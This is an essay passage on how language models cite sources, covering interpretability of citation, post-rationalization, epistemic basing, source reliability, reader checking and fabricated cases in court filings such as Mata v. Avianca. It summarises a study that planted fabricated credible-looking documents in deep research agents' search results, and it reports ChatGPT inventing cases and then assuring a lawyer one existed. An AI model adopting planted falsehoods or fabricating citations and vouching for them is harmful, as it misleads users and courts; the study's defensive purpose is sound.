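Most of these experiments change what a model reads and compare what it writes. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B to see what makes it add a citation. They gave it a one-sentence document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and asked for the capital of Uganda. In a second run, they replaced the document with an irrelevant fact of the same form. They told the model to cite the document only if it had used it. After "Kampala", the model could either open a square bracket to begin a citation or end the sentence with a full stop, so they measured how strongly it preferred the bracket.

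They then used activation patching. Activations are the numbers that a model computes for each word at each layer. The researchers copied some of them from the run with the relevant document into the run with the irrelevant one, or the other way round, and measured the preference for the bracket again. If L is that preference, the effect of a patch is

score = (L patched − L irrelevant) / (L relevant − L irrelevant).

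A score of 1 means that the patch fully restored the citation, and 0 means that it did nothing.

Patching the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore the citation or prevent it. The question was the same in both runs, so only the document could have made these activations differ. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model marks the country in the question as one that also appears in the document, and that later layers use this mark to determine whether the model cites. Many components contribute, but disrupting a single one in a middle layer removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour.

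The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most important, though one would expect them to be if the model had cited the document because it took the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may decide to cite through a shortcut that runs alongside the process that produces the answer.

This would explain why planted names attract citations, but the evidence for two separate processes is incomplete. Van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't show that it does so separately from choosing the citation. They studied one small model, with one document at a time and one sentence pattern. Their measure also can't distinguish a push towards citing from a push against ending the sentence. And because the irrelevant documents were about other subjects, a document that mentioned Uganda always contained the answer. To find out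 whether the model matches names or checks facts, they would need a document like Wallat and colleagues' second one, which mentions Berlin only for its nightlife.

Strengthening the same components on questions with several documents raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. The components therefore matter outside the original set-up, but the model still rarely cites exactly the right documents.

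Using memory may also help a model to cite well. *FACTUM* (2026) found that strong activity in a model's feed-forward layers, where many people think it stores what it learned in training, helped it to cite correctly. That is plausible, because someone who already knows the answer can recognize more quickly which document contains it. But the study tested whether citations were correct, and post-rationalized citations are often correct too, so it doesn't show whether the answers came from the cited sources.

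### Why it might matter where the answer came from

For Brandom, a speaker who defers to a source exercises a right to rely on it, but Ana never relied on the physiotherapist. She also misreported her grounds. If a newspaper link means "this is where the date came from", an operator whose model recalled the date instead of taking it from the article has also misreported where the date came from.

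A bigger practical concern arises when the source changes. Suppose the newspaper finds that the bridge closed in April and corrects its report. A model that takes the date from the report will then write "April", but one that recalls the date may keep writing "March" while linking to a page that now gives April, as the Qwen model did with the Seljuk Empire. When speakers do take their claims from a source, its corrections can reach everyone who relies on it.

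One objection is that someone who doubts the closing date wants to know when the bridge closed, and a good report settles that however the model wrote the sentence. Saxena and colleagues compared systems that cite while writing with systems that add citations afterwards, and found that citation quality depended mainly on retrieval in both cases. A source found afterwards might even be more reassuring, because the model's memory and the report would be separate grounds for the same date. But they may not be separate, since the report could have been in the training data. A model searching for a source that agrees with its answer may also pass over the council minutes, which give the closing date as April.

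### Scholars who cite what they haven't read

Writers often draft a sentence before looking for a reference, and some cite papers they have never opened. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, tried to estimate how many do this from misprints in citations of a well-known physics paper. Of about 4,300 citations, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints. One wrong page number appeared 78 times. Two people are very unlikely to make the same mistake in a four-digit number by chance, so most of these writers must have copied it from someone else's reference list.

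With D different misprints among T in total, at least T − D people copied. If everyone who introduced a new misprint had read the paper, the share of readers would be

R ≈ D/T = 45/196 ≈ 0.23.

People probably introduced some of the new misprints while copying. Allowing for this gives 0.22, and allowing for how misprints build up over time gives 0.17. Simkin and Roychowdhury settle on about 20%. They count anyone who checked the reference against the paper or a reliable database as a reader, so the share who read the paper could be lower. It could also be higher, because someone can read a paper carefully and still copy the reference from a colleague. Simkin and Roychowdhury consider this rare, but it seems easy enough to do.

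*Theory of citing* (2011), which follows up that work, compares it with two older studies. One found that 23% of papers citing both a certain book and an article repeated the book's misquotation of the article's title. The other examined a passage by Ortega that Cole and Cole had quoted with three distortions. Of the seven later papers that cited Cole and Cole and quoted the same passage, six appear to have copied it from them. The estimates differ widely, but copying is clearly common.

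A wrong page number is a nuisance, but the distorted Ortega passage does more harm, because a reader who objects to it will blame Ortega, who didn't write those words. The six who copied the passage from Cole and Cole should have cited them.

### Having, basing and showing

The dispute mixes up three things. The first is *having* a justification, meaning that good reasons for the claim are within your reach. The second is *basing* the claim on those reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines basing as the relation between a belief and a reason for which someone holds it. The third is being able to *show* a justification when asked.

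William Alston distinguished being justified in a belief from the activity of justifying it. According to lecture notes from UC Davis, he didn't require the activity for knowledge, because we would then know very little, especially about what we see. You can be justified in believing that there's milk on the table without arguing for it. Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* likewise leaves open whether someone with a justified belief can state a justification. So a person may base a belief on good reasons without being able to show them.

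Post-rationalization is the reverse case. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a lawyer who believes his client is innocent because of a tarot reading. This belief leads him to re-examine the evidence, where he finds a complicated but sound proof of the client's innocence. He understands the proof, but only the cards convince him. Lehrer thinks the lawyer knows his client is innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that on causal theories of basing, a reason must cause the belief in an appropriate way. Lehrer's verdict looks wrong on such a theory because the cards, rather than the proof, caused the lawyer's belief.

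The duty to justify is a duty to show, so the lawyer can meet it by presenting the proof in court without mentioning the cards. But he is then offering evidence that he himself is ready to defend, and he would mislead the court if he said the proof was how he came to believe in his client. Similarly, a post-rationalized link can show the reader that the bridge closed in March. But it isn't a truthful answer to "How did you get that?", which is the question it is supposed to answer if the operator offers it as deferral.

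The words "in an appropriate way" also point to a gap in Wallat and colleagues' definition. Suppose a passage about *The Dark Knight* includes a line naming Heath Ledger as the Joker. The film's title in the passage prompts the model to recall Ledger from its training, and the model never uses the line. The passage is in the retrieved set, supports the answer and helped to cause it, so the citation counts as faithful under the definition even though the model didn't get the answer from the passage.

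Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes another theory of basing, which appeals to what people would say if asked for their reasons. That seems too generous here, since a model that post-rationalizes its citations would presumably do the same with its reasons. On a different theory, roughly, you base a belief on a reason if you are disposed to revise or give up the belief when you lose the reason.

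That test gives sensible results for the scholars. Suppose an author drafts a sentence from memory and then reads the paper. If they would have cut the sentence had the paper disagreed, they now rely on the paper. An author who would have kept looking until some paper agreed does not rely on it, even if both cite the same paper.

Wallat and colleagues regard all citations that a system adds after writing the answer as unfaithful by design. This seems too strict for software like Qian and colleagues', which deletes a sentence if its sources don't support it. A source found after the model writes a sentence can't affect the wording, but it can affect whether readers see the sentence. If the operator is the speaker, that may be enough for inheritance, because the operator publishes the sentence only after the system finds that the source supports it.

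This works only if the check detects when the source contradicts the answer, and the classifiers that Abbas and colleagues tried mostly missed a changed date. An operator could test its own system the same way, by changing dates in a copy of its documents and counting how many of the old dates still reach the reader with a citation.

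## Whether the source can bear the reliance, and whether readers check

Suppose the model took the March closing date from the page it cites, but the page is a forum post by someone who misread a road sign. The poster couldn't defend the date, so Tom gains nothing by deferring to them. The citation fails on standing, the condition that the source must itself be entitled to the claim. A citation could also fail on access, if the source has excellent grounds but Tom can't get at them.

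### Six questions for an expert

Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, offers a way to test standing. He treats an appeal to an expert as an argument with two premises: the source is an expert in a subject that includes the claim, and the source asserts the claim. The conclusion that the claim is true holds only provisionally, because a listener may ask six critical questions. For the inspectors' report of a cracked beam, they would be:

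1. How credible are the inspectors as experts?
2. Are they experts in the right field?
3. What did they say that implies that a beam is cracked?
4. Are they personally reliable?
5. Do other experts agree?
6. Did they base the finding on evidence?

The third question is about support, and the other five are about standing. Walton asks whether merely raising a question defeats the argument until someone answers it, or whether the questioner needs evidence too. He settles this separately for each question. That seems right, since anyone who cites an expert should be able to name the expert's field, but a listener who calls the expert a liar should have some reason.

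Here is how four weaker sources might fare if the bridge answer relied on them.

| Source | Claim the model takes from it | Most awkward question |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post | The bridge closed on 3 March | Who is the poster? |
| Contractor's press release | The repair will last fifty years | Is the contractor biased? |
| Retracted paper | Road salt cracks this kind of steel | Is there still evidence for this? |
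| Machine-written page | The bridge carried 9,000 vehicles a day | Is there an expert at all? |

The forum post may be a better source than it looks. Seeing a barrier across a road takes no expertise, so a resident who photographed one on 3 March is a good witness to the date, though not to the cause of the crack. The poster may also answer questions, which many people who write official reports never do.

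A source's standing depends on the claim as well as the source. A contractor who issues a press release about a repair knows more about it than almost anyone, but profits if people believe it will last. The same press release could be an excellent source for what the contractor has promised, such as a completion date.

The retracted paper is harder to catch because its text may look exactly as it did before. If the journal withdrew it over unreliable data, its authors can no longer license anyone to repeat the finding. A check for support would still pass the citation, and a copy on another website may carry no retraction notice. (Journals also retract papers for reasons that leave the finding intact, such as publishing the same article twice.)

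The machine-written page is the worst of the four if its owner published it without reading it, because nobody has undertaken to defend the traffic figure. The figure may even have come from an earlier model's answer, much as the rumour about the village school came back to the person who started it. Ten such pages would look like agreement to anyone who asked the fifth question. But if an editor checked the figure and stands by it, the page does have someone to defend it.

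Even a good source may be wrong. Walton cites David Freedman's estimate that about two thirds of the findings in leading medical journals turn out to be wrong. Walton concludes that people should tentatively accept what an expert says and keep asking questions. He also warns of a "halo effect", which makes laypeople reluctant to question experts.

### What kinds of source models cite

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) put 30 questions to nine chatbots in July 2025 and graded 1,517 references on five scales, each from 1 to 4. Average authority scores ranged from 2.36 for Mistral Medium 3 to 3.27 for DeepSeek-V3. Qwen3 had the second-highest authority score, 3.22, but the lowest scores for relevance and accuracy.

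The grading may explain part of this odd result. The researchers gave nonexistent references the lowest marks for relevance and accuracy, but graded their authority from whatever details were available. An invented article attributed to a famous journal could therefore score well on authority.

Google's AI summaries cite much the same sites as its ordinary results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports that Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit made up 15% of the sources in the summaries and 17% of those in standard results. Government sites made up 6% of the sources in the summaries and 2% in standard results. Readers can answer few of Walton's questions from a web address, because a YouTube video may have been made by a bridge engineer or by someone who dislikes the council.

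### Planting a false source

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (July 2026), Zhu, Li and colleagues tested whether deep research agents can resist a source that looks credible but is false. They chose a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and had a language model write documents supporting it. The documents imitated research papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts, and they named institutions with high, medium or low authority. Five models with web search then checked each document, and the researchers kept only the 5,933 that all five classified as misleading.

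The institutions' authority seems to have come mostly from their names. In a pilot, one model suggested the "Global Wealth Dynamics Institute" as a high-authority source and the "Daily Wealth Watch Blog" as a low-authority one.

The researchers added the documents to the search results of two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models. They counted a report only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own. No report did so without planted documents, but an average of 54.7% did with one. Adding more made little difference, and the rate peaked at 61.0% with three. The next table gives the rates for three documents, along with those for Google's Gemini Deep Research.

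| Planted documents | Open-source agents | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, high authority | 61.0% | 54% |
| Paper, medium authority | 57.7% | 46% |
| Paper, low authority | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blog, high authority | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article, high authority | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post, high authority | 37.5% | 28% |

The open-source agents responded more to a document's format than to the institution behind it. Gemini gave more weight to the institution and nearly always resisted the low-authority papers. Gemini's approach is better, but it can fail when a false document carries an impressive name, whether borrowed or invented.

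Timing mattered most. The open-source agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they saw the documents before starting their research, and in 85.5% when they saw them just before writing the final report. Further research evidently gives an agent some chance to find better evidence.

Three of the five models that had classified the documents as misleading also powered the open-source agents. These models could recognize the falsehood when asked to check a document, but often missed it while writing a report. Zhu and colleagues told DeerFlow to treat everything it retrieved as unverified until it found corroboration, which lowered its rates from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%. They also had a second agent check the finished report claim by claim. Both measures together brought the rate down to 15% with one model but left it at 62% with another.

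These rates apply to agents that have already encountered a document tailored to their task, and ordinary searches may rarely return one. Gemini also received the documents as local files alongside its web search, which could have made it more likely to rely on them. But the researchers had screened out any document that fooled even one of the five checkers, so subtler falsehoods might fool agents more often. If a report took its conclusion from a planted paper and cited it, the citation would meet the conditions of support and inheritance. The reader would have to check the source itself, for example by finding out who runs the Global Wealth Dynamics Institute.

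### Who chose the source

Ana has to answer for her choice to ask the pharmacist, but Tom didn't choose any of the sources in the bridge answer. According to *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), a study of 90 days of answers, ChatGPT cited only pages that its own searches had returned, and those searches ranked pages differently from Google and Bing. Pages whose titles and paragraphs matched people's questions were cited more often, but the properties of a page explained much less about which pages were cited than the engine's own retrieval did.

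Another engine might well have given Tom different sources. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) describes an audit that found little overlap between the sources used by Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini, although Google runs all three.

A search engine's list of ten links leaves the user to choose between the contractor's press release and the inspectors' report. A system that gives an answer with one citation has already made that choice, and usually doesn't show what it passed over. This difference weakens an objection operators could make, that search engines also decide which pages people see and nobody expects them to vouch for every result. Since the operator built the system that chose the source, it should be able to explain what kind of source the system relied on, and it should know if a journal has retracted the paper. Expecting the operator to rule out every hidden bias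 would be too much.

A user who narrows the choice of sources takes on part of this responsibility. If Tom uploads the forum thread and asks for a summary, he can't complain that the model relied on a forum. Someone who writes a page to attract citations is responsible for what the page claims, but not for the model citing it instead of the inspection report.

### Putting the question to the source

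Tom could get a paywalled paper by paying, going to a library or emailing the author, but he probably won't spend 40 dollars to check one number. The abstract may be free, but it may leave out the number. He also can't tell whether the model retrieved the whole paper or only the abstract. An operator could help by quoting the relevant passage, if its licence allows.

Long documents pose a similar problem even when they are free. A link to a 300-page inspection report gives Tom access in principle, but he still has to find the part about one beam. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people check a model's answers against long documents. People who saw a model's explanation accepted more answers, and caught fewer errors, than those who had only the PDF. Those who saw passages retrieved from the document accepted fewer answers and tended to be too sceptical. For answers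 that were lists or summaries, accuracy was slightly lower with either aid than with the PDF alone. Still, a passage at least contains the source's own words, while an explanation is another claim by a machine.

Some authors can't answer readers at all, like the miller's daughter who recorded the fire and has since died. Others have too many readers to answer, like an engineer whose report a popular assistant cites to a hundred thousand people. Deferral can still work if the engineer wrote down her grounds and can respond to a serious new objection. An anonymous poster who has left the forum can't respond even to a serious objection.

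### How often readers look

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, and people clicked a source cited in the overview in only about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for query type and individual habits, though the study can't show that the overviews caused it.

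Google objected that the study had "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025). The study does have some weaknesses. The researchers reran the searches in April, when the overviews may have cited different pages, and they recorded at most three sources for each. Some people may also have checked the overview by clicking on an ordinary result, but even if every such click was a check, the total would be only about 9%. Many of the people searching had no need to check, since someone who wants to know how long to boil an egg can safely skip the citation.

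People don't check much more when they have a reason to. Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of chatbots' answers, yet the students rarely clicked on the references. They clicked most often with ChatGPT, about 12% of the time, and moved the mouse over a reference about 22% of the time. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even with systems whose references were poor. Twelve students are too few for exact rates.

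*Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) reports that even peer reviewers overlook some citations because they lack time or expertise. It adds that reviewers get little guidance on checking citations, though they increasingly have reason to distrust them.

### Trust in random and broken links

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in its answers from 1 to 10. The answers came with no citations, one or five. For some participants these were relevant pages, which software found by searching Google for the finished answer. For others they were random links from earlier participants' questions. (Even the relevant links were therefore not where the answers came from, but participants couldn't tell.)

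Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. According to the abstract, even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones. Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, just under 10%. An answer counted as checked if the participant moved the mouse over a citation, which showed the web address, so the share of answers for which they read a source must be lower.

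When participants checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. The links seem to have stopped raising trust once people saw where they led. But the researchers did not assign anyone to check, so people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to do so.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 American adults. They showed people Google's AI answers to questions about public affairs, with or without reference links, and varied whether the links were valid. Invented or broken links raised trust about as much as valid ones, which Li and Aral call a "veneer of rigor". Links clearly raised trust in answers about inflation, police oversight and jobs replaced by AI, but not in answers on the other six topics, which included vaccines and gun control.

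The two experiments differ on whether readers trust bad links less than good ones. The type of bad link might explain this. Readers can spot an address about an unrelated subject by hovering over it, but they may have to open an invented address to discover that it's wrong.

Preferences follow a similar pattern. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, let people put their own questions to two anonymous models with web search and vote for the better answer. They analysed more than 12,000 votes with a model that can be written as

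log-odds that A beats B = a − b + γz,

where a and b are the general strengths of the two systems, z is the difference between their answers in some feature, such as the number of citations, and γ is how much that feature counts. For the number of citations, γ was 0.209. Between two equally strong systems, a lead of one standardized unit would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%.

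Miroyan and colleagues then had a language model judge whether the citations in about 800 conversations supported their claims. Supporting citations had a γ of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, so voters rewarded them almost equally. This is only a correlation, and answers with more citations may have been better in other ways.

Researchers voting on answers about scientific literature were more discriminating. In *SciArena* (2025), the number of citations had a γ of only 0.039. Supporting citations helped an answer (0.155), and irrelevant or contradicting ones hurt it by about as much (−0.154). The voters' expertise probably explains much of this, since they may recognize a paper without opening it. They had also agreed to judge answers about research, while most people who ask a search tool a question want an answer so they can get on with something else.

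### The reader's share

On one view, citations let readers check a claim, and readers are responsible for whether they do. Checking works quite well for people who do it. In an interview study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 16 people answered factual questions with ChatGPT's help. They answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources. One participant found by checking that ChatGPT had given the wrong size for a Go board.

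In 4 of the 30 cases where people checked sources, though, they still gave ChatGPT's wrong answer. In a larger experiment in the same paper, the AI's answer was wrong half the time, and people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources. Li and Aral also found that links made people click more and spend longer on the results, so links don't only make readers more willing to accept an answer.

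The rival view is that readers trust citations mainly because they assume somebody has checked them. This fits the finding that broken links raised trust as much as valid ones. But these experiments measured trust, not the reasons for it, so participants may have assumed only that they *could* check the sources.

It can be sensible to trust a citation without opening it. Tom believes Ana more readily when she names the pharmacist because he could walk over and ask, and she would be embarrassed if the pharmacist contradicted her. The possibility that he might ask is enough to make Ana careful, even if he never does. A model's citation gives him the same assurance only if someone faces consequences when it is bad. If 1% of readers click and most of those who find an error just close the page, the operator has little to fear from a bad citation. Readers who trust the model's citations without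 checking are then applying a habit that works well with people to a system where it may not be justified.

Readers still have some responsibility. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that people who can't evaluate a claim themselves have a duty to evaluate the reliability of its source, within their areas of competence. By that standard, a doctor should check a citation about drug doses more carefully than Tom should, and much more carefully than a citation about a film. Hila also worries that reliable models will discourage people from trying to understand things. That makes the duty hard to keep up, because each sound citation makes the next check seem less worthwhile.

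If readers had to check everything, there would be no point in asking. It is fairer to expect them to check in proportion to what depends on the answer, as some of the peer reviewers suggested for citations in papers. Tom can trust the closing date when planning a drive, but he should read the inspection report before telling the council that its bridge is unsafe. If he doesn't, he shares the blame for the mistake about the beams. The operator is still partly to blame, because it offered the link knowing that hardly anyone would open it.

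## Invented cases in court filings

Tom can decide how much checking a council meeting deserves, but a lawyer who files a brief has less choice because court rules require her to look into her claims before she signs it. Her citations also serve a different purpose from Tom's, since a court's past decision can settle what the law is.

### What a case citation does

The inspection report gives Tom a reason to believe that a beam is cracked, but the beam would be cracked even if nobody had inspected it. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, by contrast, an appeal court's ruling on a point of law helps make the law what it is, because it binds the courts below.

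In *Authority and Authorities*, Schauer (2008) explains this by saying that authority is "content-independent". Most reasons depend on their content. Schauer eats spinach because it is good for him, and if it weren't, he would have no reason to eat it. But a parent who has run out of arguments and shouts "Because I said so!" gives a reason that depends only on who is speaking. A higher court's ruling works the same way. In 1916 New York's highest court held that a carmaker could be liable to a consumer it had no contract with. Judges in the state's lower courts then had to follow that rule, even if they thought it was a bad one.

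People rely on authority outside the law too. Schauer believes global warming is a problem because scientists he trusts have concluded that it is. But he has to choose which scientists to trust, and they could be wrong. A judge doesn't choose which higher courts to follow and has to follow them even when she thinks they reasoned badly.

A federal trial judge in Manhattan must follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit, the federal appeal court for New York, but can ignore the appeal courts for other regions. Lawyers call rulings from those other courts "persuasive authority", which Schauer considers a contradiction. A judge persuaded by a ruling's reasoning would find it equally persuasive from someone with no authority, and a judge who follows a ruling because a court made it doesn't need persuading. He prefers to call such rulings "optional".

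A lawyer who cites a binding case can meet the standing condition for deferral more easily, because the court's authority is enough and the lawyer need not show that the court reasoned well. The inheritance condition hardly matters, because lawyers usually start with the client's position and then look for cases that support it. Nobody takes a citation in a brief as an account of how the lawyer formed a view.

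Whether a cited source exists and supports the claim matters more for case law than for testimony. If nobody surveyed the traffic on the bridge, it may still have carried 9,000 vehicles a day. But if a lawyer's only authority for a rule is a case that no court decided, there may be no such rule, although a statute or another case could still supply it. Support is also harder to establish, because only the court's ruling on the point it had to decide is binding, not a judge's passing remarks.

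### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. His firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". The chatbot answered without searching, so it could only generate cases from its training.

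Judge Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) quotes Schwartz's prompts to ChatGPT. Schwartz first told it to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the limitations period, which it did without citing any cases. He then asked for supporting case law, for "specific holdings" and for more cases. In the judge's words, "the chatbot complied by making them up". Every prompt asked for support for one side, so the only honest answer would have been that ChatGPT had none.

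Schwartz's side later admitted that six of the decisions did not exist. In one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, Susan Varghese sues over a death, but a few lines later the plaintiff is Anish Varghese, who couldn't board an overbooked flight. The docket number and page reference belong to other, real cases, much as the DOIs led to unrelated articles. *Varghese* also cites further cases that don't exist. Another invented decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as precedent.

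Only one of the six invented cases, *Miller v. United Airlines*, was supposedly decided by the Second Circuit, whose rulings the judge had to follow. The other five would not have bound the judge even if they had been real.

Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca checked that it flowed well but read none of the cases. Avianca's lawyers replied that they couldn't find most of them. The judge couldn't find several either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. In April 2023 LoDuca filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Schwartz drafted the accompanying affidavit, which attributed the excerpts to an unnamed "online database".

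Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* but could not find it. He testified that he thought the case might be unpublished or difficult to get, and that it never occurred to him that ChatGPT could have made it up.

### Asking the chatbot about its own cases

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. In May he told the court that ChatGPT had assured him its content was reliable. In June he said that the same answers had confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT had no regard for the truth. Castel treated this change of story as evidence of bad faith.

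On either account, the assurance was useless as a check, because ChatGPT had no way to look up *Varghese* and produced the assurance in the same way it had produced the case.

Paseri and Durante (2025) argue in *Examining epistemological challenges of large language models in law* that language models cannot step back from their own sentences and defend the accuracy of what they wrote. This seems too strong as a general claim, since a model with access to a case database can look up a case and report what it finds. But the claim fits Schwartz's exchange, in which ChatGPT produced a statement about its earlier statement without checking anything.

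The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to each real judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found bad faith in what he called "conscious avoidance" and in false statements to the court. LoDuca, for instance, had asked for more time, saying he was on vacation when in fact Schwartz was. The judge added that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the truth soon after Avianca questioned the cases. He therefore sanctioned them at least as much for defending the citations as for filing them.

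### The duty to check

The main rule in *Mata* was Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who files a paper, with or without a lawyer, certifies that they believe, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a reasonable case for changing it. A lawyer doesn't break the rule just by being wrong about the law. But Castel reasoned that an invented opinion is not existing law and can't support a case for changing the law. The duty continues after filing if the lawyer keeps defending the argument.

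England has no single equivalent, but barristers and solicitors have professional duties not to mislead the court, and courts can punish them for contempt. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (June 2025), a barrister had cited five cases that didn't exist. The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. It heard the case together with one in which 18 of 45 cited authorities didn't exist. The judges found it extraordinary that the solicitor in that second case had relied on his own client for legal research, which the client had done with AI. The court warned of penalties ranging from a public rebuke to contempt proceedings and referral to the police, according to *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026) in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес.

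A lawyer's signature on a filing adds a promise to the ordinary duty to justify, like Ana's promise to check the pharmacy's hours for her sick neighbour. "I relied on the tool" doesn't excuse breaking that promise, because a lawyer who names ChatGPT as her source admits that she didn't open the cases. Relying on a person is no excuse either. LoDuca relied on a colleague of more than 25 years, and that didn't help him.

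This also explains why courts often don't need to find out which tool produced a citation. In July 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, sanctioned a lawyer over two nonexistent opinions and at least five nonexistent quotations. He would say only that they "did not come from a verified review" of the opinions. Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026) reports that the judges suspected AI, but expected accurate work whether AI or the lawyer had made up the citations. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) describes a similar ruling by Nebraska's Supreme Court in December. The lawyer denied that AI had written the relevant section and couldn't explain how two invented cases had got into it. The court referred her for possible discipline without deciding where the cases came from.

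Lawyers may still delegate work, including checking, but the lawyer who signs has to answer for the result. Castel begins his opinion by noting that good lawyers get help from juniors, students and databases, and that using a reliable AI tool is not improper in itself.

### From the signature to the case

A challenge to the brief in *Mata* could pass through four stages, and the deferral fails at each of them.

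| Who is challenged | Answer | Why the deferral fails |
|---|---|---|
| LoDuca, who signed | Schwartz did the research | LoDuca had certified a reasonable inquiry and made none |
| Schwartz, who wrote the brief | ChatGPT supplied the cases | ChatGPT had no grounds to offer for them |
| ChatGPT | *Varghese* is a real case | No court decided it |
| The author of *Varghese* | Earlier cases support the ruling | There is no author, and several of the earlier cases don't exist |

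Only the first stage resembles the case of Ana and the pharmacist. Schwartz was a person who had told LoDuca something and could answer for it, and the judge questioned him under oath. If Schwartz had read real cases that supported the argument, LoDuca could have met a challenge to the brief by referring it to Schwartz, though LoDuca might still have broken his own duty to inquire.

In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), California's Court of Appeal described how invented material passes from model to lawyer, in a passage that the barristers' magazine Counsel quotes: "AI hallucinates facts and law to an attorney, who takes them as real". An Australian judge objected in the same year to the word "hallucinations" as an attempt to legitimise the use of AI, and preferred "fabricated" or "fake". Either word is acceptable if it doesn't obscure who is responsible, since a lawyer who says the model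 hallucinated has explained the error but is still responsible for filing it.

The lawyer in *Noland* said he had written the drafts himself, used ChatGPT to improve the writing, and run the results through other AI tools to look for errors. Of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief, 21 were false, and the court fined him $10,000. Using a second model is a better check than asking the first one about its own work, but neither check replaces reading the cases.

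The court in *Noland* also refused to make the lawyer pay his opponents' legal fees, because they hadn't noticed the false quotations either. Paseri and Durante describe law as a practice in which an opponent and a third party scrutinize every claim. Court filings should therefore be among the places where a bad citation is most likely to be caught, since the opponent has a strong motive to look it up. The opponents did so in *Mata*, but in *Noland* the court had to do it.

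### How many cases there are

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The latest published count is 2,334, reported in Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (23 November 2026).

| Date | Decisions in the database |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 116 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
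| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The first figure comes from the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), and the October figure comes from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

The main categories match failures described earlier. Invented cases fail on existence. False quotations and misdescribed cases fail on support when the case itself is real. One filing can contain all three, and the entry for *Mata* lists ten invented cases, one false quotation and seven misdescribed cases. (The lawyers admitted to six inventions, so the ten may include cases that the invented opinions cited.)

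In October, Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries in the database, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The entries for lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The tool is usually unknown, but 117 of the lawyers' entries name one. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers.

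The number of new cases may now be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and thinks hallucinations are not a major problem overall. That may be right, but some of the fall could be due to delays in adding decisions to the database. It grew by 150 decisions between 10 October and 23 November, of which at most 117 date from the fourth quarter and at least 33 are older. The figures for recent quarters will probably rise as more older decisions are added.

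The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and others prepare with AI. It also misses invented cases that nobody notices, that an opponent points out privately, or that a judge ignores. Coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. In Britain, where many lower-court decisions are never published, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October.

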